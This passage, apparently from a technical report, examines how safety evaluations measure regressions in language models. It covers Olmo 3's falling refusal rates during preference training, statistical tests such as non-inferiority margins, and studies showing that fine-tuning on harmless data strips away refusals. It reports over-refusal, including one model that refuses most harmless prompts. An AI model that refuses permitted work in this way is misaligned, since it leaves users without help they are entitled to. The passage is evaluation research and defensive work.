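Ettinger and colleagues call the six tests "development" evaluations because they ran them during training. They kept four others, StrongREJECT, ToxiGen, BBQ and WMDP, as "unseen" evaluations. The split is useful because a team that repeatedly adjusts its recipe while watching a test may end up with a recipe that suits that test better than it suits other prompts. The Olmo 3 report makes the same division for instruction following, with IFEval as the development test and IFBench as the unseen one.

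The safety development tests are also close to the training data. The Instruct SFT set contains 49,965 prompts from WildJailbreak and 49,373 from WildGuardMix, which includes WildGuardTest. The team removed training examples whose text overlapped heavily with test questions, but the remaining prompts can still resemble the test prompts in style. Good scores on these tests may therefore overstate how well the model handles other harmful requests.

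| Unseen test, higher is better | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: final | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5 | 89.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.1 |
| ToxiGen | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BBQ accuracy | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| WMDP error rate | 39.4 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 45.5 |

StrongREJECT and ToxiGen both measure how the model responds to harmful requests. The StrongREJECT score fell during DPO at both model sizes, while ToxiGen stayed at its ceiling. BBQ partly measures reading skill. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could be relevant to weapons, and the published score is the share the model gets wrong. A model that learns more science therefore gets a lower WMDP safety score, whether or not it has become more willing to help with harm.

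Including these four tests in the average would not have made the fall more visible. For the 32B model, the average of all ten tests would have been 87.3 after SFT, 84.4 after DPO and 84.9 at the end, a net loss of 2.4 points. The unseen tests are more useful when reported separately. On the 7B model, for example, StrongREJECT fell by 4.3 points during DPO while the development average rose by 0.4.

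### An outside audit of the 7B checkpoints

Latif and colleagues independently tested twelve 7B checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family. They used 1,200 AILuminate prompts and 436 of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts, because a loading error lost the other four. Each model answered each prompt once, using greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave harmful help.

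| Unsafe rate | After SFT | After DPO | Final | Change during DPO, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, AILuminate | 4.8% | 8.9% | 9.8% | +4.1 (2.1 to 6.1) |
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.9% | +2.3 (−0.3 to 4.9) |
| Think, AILuminate | 13.8% | 18.2% | 15.3% | +4.4 (1.5 to 7.3) |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.6% | +3.3 (−0.8 to 7.4) |

The unsafe rate rose during DPO in both branches and on both benchmarks. Latif and colleagues give no intervals for these changes. The intervals in the table are approximations calculated from the rates and prompt counts, with the two checkpoints' answers treated as independent samples. By this calculation, the rises on AILuminate are statistically clear, but those on SORRY-Bench could be due to chance. Since every checkpoint answered the same prompts, comparing the labels prompt by prompt would probably give narrower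 intervals.

Variation between runs also adds some uncertainty. When the team ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint again with the same greedy setting, its unsafe rate was 5.4% on AILuminate instead of 4.8%, and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench instead of 3.0%. The rise on AILuminate is much larger than that variation, but the rise on SORRY-Bench is less certain.

The increases during DPO were larger with SORRY-Bench's own judge, from 14.2% to 24.9% for Instruct and from 34.9% to 46.3% for Think. Both rises are clear by the same approximate calculation. But this judge applies a broader standard than Claude Haiku 4.5. It counted 17% to 23% of answers from three leading commercial models as fulfilling the request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked only 3% to 6% of those models' SORRY-Bench answers unsafe.

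The changes between SFT and the end of training are less uniform. In the Instruct branch, the unsafe rate on AILuminate doubled from the SFT checkpoint to the final model, a clear rise of 5.0 points (interval 2.9 to 7.1). In the Think branch, reinforcement learning brought the rate back down, and the final model does not differ clearly from the SFT checkpoint on either benchmark.

Latif and colleagues do publish paired intervals for the difference between the two finished models. The Think model's unsafe rate was higher by 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5) and by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (1.2 to 6.2). The branches differ in training data and objectives as well as in the use of reasoning, so this gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

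The audit's results conflict in places with those of the developers' own tests. The Think model's development average rose from 65.8 to 67.7 during DPO, but Latif and colleagues found that harmful help increased. The Instruct model improved on HarmBench but got worse on AILuminate, although both use plain wording. The two benchmarks cover different hazards, such as copyright requests in HarmBench and specialised advice in AILuminate, so a model could improve on one and decline on the other. The judges and decoding settings also differed. Neither set of results includes human labels that could resolve the conflict.

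### A correction of over-refusal?

A more favourable reading is that DPO mainly corrected excessive caution. The 32B Instruct model refused 13.1% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts after SFT, but the final model refused 1.2%. The adversarial wording makes harmless and harmful prompts look alike, so a model that becomes more willing to answer one kind will probably answer more of the other.

A standard measure from signal detection theory separates how well a model tells the two kinds of prompt apart from how readily it refuses:

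d′ = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

Here z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. The 32B model's d′ was 2.1 after SFT, 2.7 after DPO and 2.5 at the end. On this measure, the model got no worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts and may have improved. Its threshold for refusing rose, so it refused only when the signs of harm were stronger. The later d′ values are rough because they depend on a handful of refused harmless prompts. A higher d′ also doesn't help the potential victims of the harmful requests that the model now answers. It no longer refuses 39.5% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak.

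Some of those answers may be harmless, however. The three scores that fell most for the 32B model all count refusals, so they can count a safe completion as a failure. WildGuardTest also uses adversarial prompts but checks whether the output is harmful, and the share of harmful outputs rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%. This suggests the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harmful help. Harmless answers don't explain the whole change, though, since the graded StrongREJECT score also fell, and Latif and colleagues found more harmful answers from the 7B model.

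Comparison with other models also favours Olmo 3. The final 32B Instruct model had a higher safety average than all seven comparison models, which scored between 68.8 and 85.8. It also refused more of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts than any of them, although the best of the seven refused only 50.9%. The final 7B model had a higher safety average than all six of its comparison models except its predecessor, OLMo 2. Someone choosing between finished models could reasonably prefer Olmo 3, even though its SFT checkpoint was more cautious.

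The average can also hide over-refusal. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from LLM360, refused 99.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. It still averaged 88.5, within half a point of the 32B Instruct model after DPO, which behaved in almost the opposite way on WildJailbreak and answered 99.6% of the harmless prompts.

### The Think models moved the other way

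The Think models' averages rose at every stage. Olmo 3.1 Think came from extending the 32B model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Think models | After SFT | After DPO | Final Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B safety average | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | – |
| 7B, harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | 23.4 | 27.5 | 39.0 | – |
| 32B safety average | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
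| 32B, harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| 32B, harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 |

They started from a much lower level than the Instruct models, so they had more room to improve. The extra reinforcement learning raised the 32B average by almost 15 points, although the training data for it had no safety category. Part of that gain came from greater general caution, since the model also refused more harmless prompts.

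Latif and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without safety data can make a model more or less likely to help with harmful requests. Five "RL-Zero" models, trained directly from the 7B base model on different tasks, had unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench between 10.3% (instruction following) and 55.7% (general chat), compared with 39.0% for the base model. A developer therefore can't assume that training on harmless tasks without safety data will leave safety unchanged, or that it will reduce it.

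### What the developers discussed

The Olmo 3 report's main text on the Instruct models discusses mathematics, instruction following, tool use and answer length, but not the fall in refusals, which appears only in the appendix tables. When the team removed safety prompts from a trial DPO mix, the average of nine capability tests fell from 54.3 to 51.0. The published comparison doesn't include safety scores.

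The report's discussion also omits an improvement in safety. Ettinger and colleagues write that most of Olmo 3.1 Think's benchmarks outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following "remain largely unchanged", apart from a drop on the chat test AlpacaEval, but their table shows the safety average rising by 14.8 points. Safety seems to have received little attention in the discussion whether it rose or fell. The report gives the run-to-run variation of 14 benchmarks but not of the safety average, so readers can't tell whether a change such as the 7B model's 0.4 points is more than noise.

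The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) acknowledges the problem elsewhere. An article on its website describes experiments by the interpretability company Goodfire to trace the source of "a known regression" in Olmo. Preference training had improved the model's general capabilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as fiction. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used another method and found a similar pattern in the 7B Instruct model: safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during DPO. They could partly predict the changes in the model's values from the DPO data alone, before any training.

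The preferred answers in the DPO data are a more likely cause of the fall in refusals than a shortage of safety prompts. A shortage can't fully explain the fall, because safety prompts' share of the data doubled from about 5% in Instruct SFT to 10% in DPO, the stage where refusals fell. Many of the preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B with its thinking mode off, which refused only 25.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts in Ettinger and colleagues' tests. Goodfire also linked part of the regression to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it, which supports the view that the preferred answers contributed.

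## How large a fall a safety test can detect

The smallest fall in safety that a test can reliably detect depends mainly on the number of prompts. In the outside audit of Olmo 3, the rise in harmful help during DPO was statistically clear on AILuminate but not on SORRY-Bench, partly because the audit used almost three times as many AILuminate prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that most studies of changes in model behaviour report single rates without the error analysis needed to interpret them.

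### "No significant difference" and "no worse"

Let p₁ be the unsafe rate before training, measured on n₁ prompts, and p₂ the rate after training, measured on n₂ prompts. The standard error of the difference, which describes how much it typically varies by chance, is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The 95% confidence interval is the measured difference in unsafe rates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 100 prompts per model and a measured unsafe rate of 10% for both, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points and the interval is about ±8 points. The true unsafe rate could have risen by 8 points even though the measured rates are identical.

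A difference is "significant" at the usual 5% level if this interval excludes zero. A small test has a wide interval, which usually includes zero whether or not safety has changed. To show that a model is no worse, the interval has to exclude every rise large enough to matter. The table applies both standards to invented results, with 2 points as the smallest rise that matters:

| Prompts per model | Unsafe rate before → after | 95% interval on the rise, in points | Significant rise? | Rise of 2 points ruled out? |
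|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% → 10% | −8.3 to +8.3 | No | No |
| 100 | 10% → 15% | −4.1 to +14.1 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 10% → 10% | −1.2 to +1.2 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10% → 11% | +0.2 to +1.8 | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows all show "no significant difference", but only the 5,000-prompt test supports a claim of "no worse". In the last row, the model has become less safe, but by an amount too small to matter under the chosen limit.

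One of Kaplan's comparisons resembles the second row. The reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 78.6% afterwards. Kaplan treats the fall as within the noise, because this set of requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. A paper could therefore correctly report "no significant change" even though the model's refusal rate may have fallen by 8.5 points.

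### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by at least the margin δ. The model passes only if the data rule this out:

(p₂ − p₁) + z × SE < δ

The left-hand side is the upper confidence limit for the rise in the unsafe rate. A model whose unsafe rate rises by exactly δ has a 2.5% chance of passing with z = 1.96 and a 5% chance with z = 1.645.

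Drug regulators use the same test. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets the error rate at 2.5%. It lists "non-inferior safety" as a possible aim of a trial, which means showing that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the same calculation for effectiveness but explicitly excludes drug safety.

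The number of prompts needed per model is:

n = (z + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ Δ²

Δ is the difference to detect in a significance test, or the margin in a non-inferiority test, where the calculation assumes that training has not changed the true rate. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance that the significance test detects the difference or that the non-inferiority test passes a model whose true rate has not changed.

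- Telling an unsafe rate of 2% from one of 4% takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.02², or about 1,140 prompts per model.
- Showing "no worse by more than 1 point" at a rate of 2% takes (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01², or about 2,420 prompts per model. At the regulators' stricter error rate, it takes about 3,080.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. Comparing models on rare harms takes especially large samples because the differences that matter are small. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing harm rates of 0.4% and 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

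Common benchmarks have too few prompts for a 1-point margin if researchers compare only the two overall rates. The next table applies the formulas to tests from earlier sections, assuming one answer per prompt, no change in the true rate and the 2.5% error rate.

| Test | Harmful prompts | 95% interval at a 10% unsafe rate | Smallest margin with 80% power, 10% unsafe rate | Smallest margin with 80% power, 2% unsafe rate |
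|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | ±4.7 points | 6.7 points | 3.1 points |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | ±4.0 points | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |
| AILuminate, public set | 1,200 | ±2.4 points | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| WildJailbreak, harmful part | 2,000 | ±1.9 points | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |

These formulas are unreliable when only a few answers are unsafe. When none are, the formulas give a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies perfect precision. A common rule of thumb in that case puts the upper 95% limit on the true rate at about 3/n, so zero unsafe answers out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

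### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Researchers usually give both checkpoints the same prompts, which allows a more precise comparison. Some prompts are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out when researchers compare the answers prompt by prompt. Let b be the share of prompts on which the answer changes from safe to unsafe, and c the share on which it changes from unsafe to safe. The rise in the unsafe rate is b − c, and its standard error is:

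SE_paired = √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n]

If the unsafe rate is 2% before and after training, and half of the unsafe answers come from the same prompts both times, then b and c are each 1%. Pairing then reduces the number of prompts needed for a 1-point margin from 2,420 to about 1,240, or from 3,080 to about 1,570 at the stricter error rate. If the two models fail on unrelated prompts, pairing barely reduces the number.

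Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version that works for any kind of score:

SE_paired = √[SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation]

A and B are the two models, and the correlation is between their scores on the same questions. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra answers. Readers can't calculate this gain from two published percentages, so Miller recommends that papers also report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can account for such a correlation when estimating how many questions a test needs.

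For yes-or-no labels, the exact McNemar test compares the number of changes in each direction and suits small counts. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses it for comparisons on the same items, with a preregistered margin of 2 points.

Related prompts cause the opposite problem, because ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten unrelated requests. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for such grouped data.

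Answers to the same prompt are also related, so sampling more of them makes each prompt's score less random but doesn't show how the model would respond to other prompts. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Beyond that, more answers help little, and detecting a much smaller difference requires more questions.

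*Stateful CARS* (2026), a small study of AI agents, shows how this limits a non-inferiority test. The researchers set a margin of 10 points and ran six variants of their system on the same 15 tasks, so the 90 paired runs covered only 15 independent tasks. Four variants failed the test only because their intervals were wider than the margin. The paper describes this as a lack of power and "not evidence of harm".

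### A ten-point fall that disappeared

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Gains* how a small test can create a false alarm. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions to mathematics problems, in two main versions. One, called STaR, kept solutions that matched the known answer, and the other kept those that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts. They also measured refusals of harmful requests to check for side effects.

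The STaR model's refusal rate fell by 10 points on a test of 10 prompts. With one answer per prompt, a single changed answer would move the rate by that much. The rate also did not fall steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint, which suggested noise. The fall would have been easy to believe because it agreed with earlier reports that self-training reduces safety.

The team then used 50 prompts with four answers each and ran this larger test three times on the same stored checkpoints, so any difference between the runs comes from the measurement and not from training.

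| Change in refusal rate, in points (95% interval) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | −5.0 | −1.0 (−8.5 to +6.5) | −0.5 (−6.8 to +5.8) |
| Majority vote | −1.5 | −11.5 (−19.6 to −3.4) | −0.5 (−8.0 to +7.0) |

The STaR model's 10-point fall disappeared. The majority-vote model had a statistically significant fall of 11.5 points in the second run, but almost no change in the first and third. If the researchers had done only one run, they could have published a safety regression based on the second or a clean result based on the third.

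Treating the 200 answers as independent would have given a standard error of 3.2 to 3.5 points. Allowing for the repeated prompts raised it to between 4.4 and 5.7 points. Even with 50 prompts, the smallest change the test could detect with 80% power was 9 to 12 points, about as large as the effect in question.

Xu and colleagues therefore conclude only that self-training changed safety by less than about 11 points, if at all. Even this is somewhat too strong, because 11 points is roughly the smallest change the test can detect, not a confidence limit, and the interval from the second run extends to a fall of 19.6 points. They estimate the extra cost of the larger refusal test at $2, so cost does little to justify relying on 10 prompts.

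### Seeds and temperatures

A confidence interval calculated from one set of answers covers only part of the uncertainty. Training is partly random, since the random seed can determine, for example, the order of the examples. The answers also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured both effects on 150 checkpoints. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions. They also made versions of the datasets with answers written by the Llama model. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They tested each checkpoint on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests at temperatures of 0 and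 0.7.

In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another after four passes through Dolly, with the same data and all other training settings unchanged. Repeated tests of a single checkpoint at temperature 0.7 also gave different scores, and the fine-tuned models usually varied more than the originals. For the Llama models, the higher temperature raised the average unsafe rate, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team using only one seed might have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference for Mistral.

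Fine-tuning on the original datasets raised the unsafe rate of both open models with every seed, so a single run would have been enough to show that these datasets reduced safety, but not to rank two recipes a few points apart.

If a paper claims that one released checkpoint is no worse than its predecessor, a large enough set of prompts can settle the question, because only those two sets of weights matter. A paper that claims a training method preserves safety also needs several training runs with different seeds. In Xu and colleagues' mathematics results, the seed made a large difference. For the majority-vote method, the ratio of problems lost to problems gained had an interval of 0.46 to 0.79 when they considered only the choice of problems, but three training seeds gave ratios from 0.55 to 1.53.

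*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) varied only the sampling settings and did no training. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times each, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. The average share was 24.9%, and it fell to between 11.4% and 17.8% when Larsen merged partial help with either refusal or full help, so some of the instability came from borderline answers.

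For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer gave a different label from the majority of the 20 answers for 7.5% of prompts. The error depended strongly on temperature when Larsen compared single answers with the majority of five at the same temperature:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts misclassified by a single answer | 1.3% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 9.7% |
| Misclassified by the majority of three answers | 0.3% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.2% |

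One random answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of a model's average unsafe rate. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel, so these errors do not imply that the overall rate is wrong by 7.5 points. The instability matters most for claims about individual prompts, such as a list of requests that the model "no longer refuses". The majority label can also hide risk, because a prompt that produces harmful help in 8 of 20 answers is still labeled a refusal if the other 12 are refusals.

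Testing at temperature 0 reduces noise, but it measures the model in a setting that its users may not choose. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing the settings that users can select. Outputs can also vary at temperature 0, because small rounding differences on the graphics processor can change a word. In Larsen's test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text all five times for only 17.6% of prompts.

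### Missed losses and false alarms

Suppose training doubles a model's true unsafe rate from 5% to 10%, and researchers test each checkpoint on a separate set of 100 prompts. They would have only about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant rise. In about one test in nine, the measured rate would not rise, and the paper could report that safety held steady.

The same test also overestimates the losses it detects. With 100 prompts, an observed rise must be roughly 7 points or more to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true rise of 5 points. Something similar may have happened in Kaplan's study. A preliminary run with few questions suggested that harmful training data had made a model's answers about 18 points less aligned on one measure. When Kaplan wrote new questions and repeated the test, the fall was 12 points.

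Weak tests can also show losses in a model that hasn't changed. If a developer requires the new score to be at least as high as the old one, nearly half of unchanged models will fail by chance. A significance test reduces this to about 5% per score, counting both gains and losses. But a paper with seven independent safety scores would still have a 30% chance of at least one significant change. *evalci* offers standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

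Xu et al. and Kaplan both recommend testing the original model twice, using exactly the same procedure as for the trained model. Any difference between the two results is due to chance. However, a single repeat gives only one such difference, which is a poor estimate of how much results usually vary.

### Precise tests that miss the change

Even a very large test can fail to detect a fall if it measures the wrong thing. EMA's draft calls the ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". In a trial without it, two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the chance of falsely finding non-inferiority but not of falsely finding that one treatment is better.

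ToxiGen can miss a large fall in safety because of its ceiling effect. The 32B Olmo 3 Instruct model would pass a non-inferiority test on ToxiGen with a margin well below 1 point, even though its refusals on WildJailbreak fell sharply.

Developers can check for this by also testing a model that they know is less safe. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with a known share of subtly harmful answers. One set of questions measured whether the model would seek more resources or autonomy than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, the version trained on 75% harmful advice gave the aligned answer at a rate within 3 points of the version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its rate was 30 points lower than that version's. The first result was precise, but it applied only with reasoning on.

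### Choosing the margin

Researchers need to fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose one that the model passes. In an example from outside safety, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) measured how much a model's accuracy changed when another model challenged its answers, and set a margin of 5 points before the main runs. The trained model passed, with an interval from −1.5 to +6.1 points, and the base model failed, with an interval from −28.8 to −13.5 points.

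The size of the margin should depend on the harm. In an earlier guideline, EMA required the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds, and accepted that no single rule could cover every situation. A 1-point rise in rude answers and a 1-point rise in usable help with a weapon have very different consequences, so a single margin for an average safety score makes little sense. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* similarly advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a human review.

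The choice of margin also depends on how many people use the model. If a public chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, a margin of 1 point would allow up to 100 additional harmful answers a day. If a research prototype receives 50 such requests a month, the same margin would allow up to one every two months. Developers who publish a model's weights can't know how many people will use it and can't withdraw it later, which is a reason to choose a smaller margin.

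A margin can be absolute or relative to the old rate. *Lost at C* (2022) tested whether programmers using AI assistants introduced at most 10% more security bugs per line of code. If a model's unsafe rate is 2%, a 10% relative margin is only 0.2 percentage points, and an unpaired test would need about 77,000 prompts per model. An absolute margin of 1 percentage point is far easier to test, but it would allow the unsafe rate to rise by half.

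The allowed rise in a model's unsafe rate could also be chosen the way the FDA judges a new drug's effectiveness. The FDA starts from the known benefit of the existing drug and decides how much of it the new one must preserve. If safety training had reduced a model's unsafe rate from 60% to 5%, preserving 95% of that 55-point improvement would allow a rise of 2.75 points. But this is only a starting point, because a large past improvement doesn't make an additional harmful answer any less serious.

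The smallest margin a test can support may still be too large to accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* notes that 2 points is about the smallest margin its paired comparisons can show, a limit set by the test rather than by how much harm is acceptable. Judge errors add to the problem because they shrink the measured change, so the margin on the measured rate has to be smaller than the margin on the true rate. For rare and very serious harms, even the largest practical number of prompts may be too few, and developers would have to read every newly unsafe answer and investigate its cause.

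A university group that can run only 440 prompts can still publish the upper confidence limit on the rise alongside the two scores. Readers could then compare that limit with the margin their own use allows. *Lost at C* similarly released its data and analysis so that organisations facing different threats could test other limits.

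## Safety after fine-tuning on harmless data

Supervised fine-tuning can make a chat model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Several studies measured increases of 10 to 70 percentage points in the rate of unsafe responses, which a test with a few hundred prompts can easily detect. Others found small increases or none, depending on the dataset, the amount of data and the training settings.

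### The first results

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that already refused most harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained both on the general instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Each run made one pass through the data, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

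The team tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. Later papers call this benchmark HEx-PHI. GPT-4 rated the harm of each answer from 1 to 5, given the policy and the instruction. The unsafe rate below is the share of answers rated 5.

| Model | Training data | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
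| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

All five rises are statistically clear. The smallest is 11.5 points, with an approximate 95% interval of 7.9 to 15.1 points. The starting rates differ within each model because each dataset came with its own system prompt, but the team used each dataset's prompt both before and after training.

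Safety fell more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with all the datasets. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these areas less well. They also tested deliberate attempts to remove safeguards, which reduced safety much more.

### Replications with newer models

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the Alpaca experiment on two newer models with as few as 100 examples. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25.

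| Model and method | Unsafe rate before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

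The most dramatic result, 75.4% after 100 examples, comes from a run that also damaged the model's general knowledge, lowering its MMLU score by 14 points. Few developers would release such a model, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of capability as comparatively mild. The Llama run with LoRA and 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice, because the model lost only 3 points on MMLU while its unsafe rate rose by almost 39 points. With the same training, Qwen's unsafe rate rose by only 1.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 330 prompts.

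A better starting safety score gave little protection. Guo and colleagues gave the Llama model extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and both versions began with an unsafe rate of 0%. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the rates rose to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively.

LoRA doesn't reliably preserve safety either. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, used it to train three chat models for ten passes on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 from Alpaca. The average unsafe rate over six sets of requests, most of them adversarially worded, rose from 6.1% to 61.2% for Llama 2, from 5.7% to 71.3% for Llama 3 and from 18.9% to 69.1% for Qwen2. These figures come from keyword matching, which tends to overcount unsafe responses, but harm ratings by GPT-4o also rose sharply. In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA training raised average unsafe rates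 from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases after training on instruction-following and commonsense data.

Fine-tuning on narrow tasks can have the same effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher unsafe rates for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on school mathematics (GSM8K), sentiment classification or code. In Du and colleagues' experiments, training on GSM8K alone raised Llama 2's rate from 6.1% to 51.4%.

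### The case that poor training settings are to blame

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the loss of safety is avoidable. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and the batch size, the number of examples used for each update. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Dolly, better settings cut the unsafe rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.6%. The model's score on the chat test MT-Bench rose from 4.46 to 4.89, so the lower unsafe rate was not simply a result of the model learning less.

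Keeping a running average of the weights during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point, lowered the unsafe rate further, to 2.7%. Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the original model's weights. As the noise increased, safety disappeared while chat quality declined only slowly, which helps explain why large, unstable updates are so damaging.

The choice of dataset mattered as much as the settings. The same model had an unsafe rate of 18.5% after training on Alpaca. After training on Orca, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, the rate was 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. Its MT-Bench scores were about as good after Orca as after Alpaca. A team that used Orca could honestly report unchanged safety, but the result wouldn't apply to another dataset.

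There are three reasons to doubt that good settings solve the problem. First, the main comparison omits the original model, so it shows that one recipe is safer than another but not whether 4.6% is a loss of safety. Second, those rates come from keyword matching on plain requests. On WildJailbreak's adversarially worded requests, better settings lowered the unsafe rate only from 57.5% to 48.9%, and the model answered fewer of the harmless ones (74.8%, down from 80.5%). Third, Qi and colleagues found safety losses even with the official recommended settings, although a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the losses worse, in line with Kim and colleagues' argument.

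Studies differ on how longer training affects safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafe rate on Alpaca fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five, perhaps because overfitting had made the model worse at answering anything. Fraser and colleagues found that the rate of harmful help rose or stayed level with more passes. Kim and colleagues saw it fall from 15.6% to 8.6%, but only at a low learning rate.

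Prompt templates, the fixed text around a user's message, are another possible source of disagreement. Fraser and colleagues list them among the factors that change safety scores. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Lyu and colleagues attribute to templates a "crucial role" in keeping models aligned after fine-tuning. A "before" score copied from a developer's report can therefore mislead if the developer used a different template.

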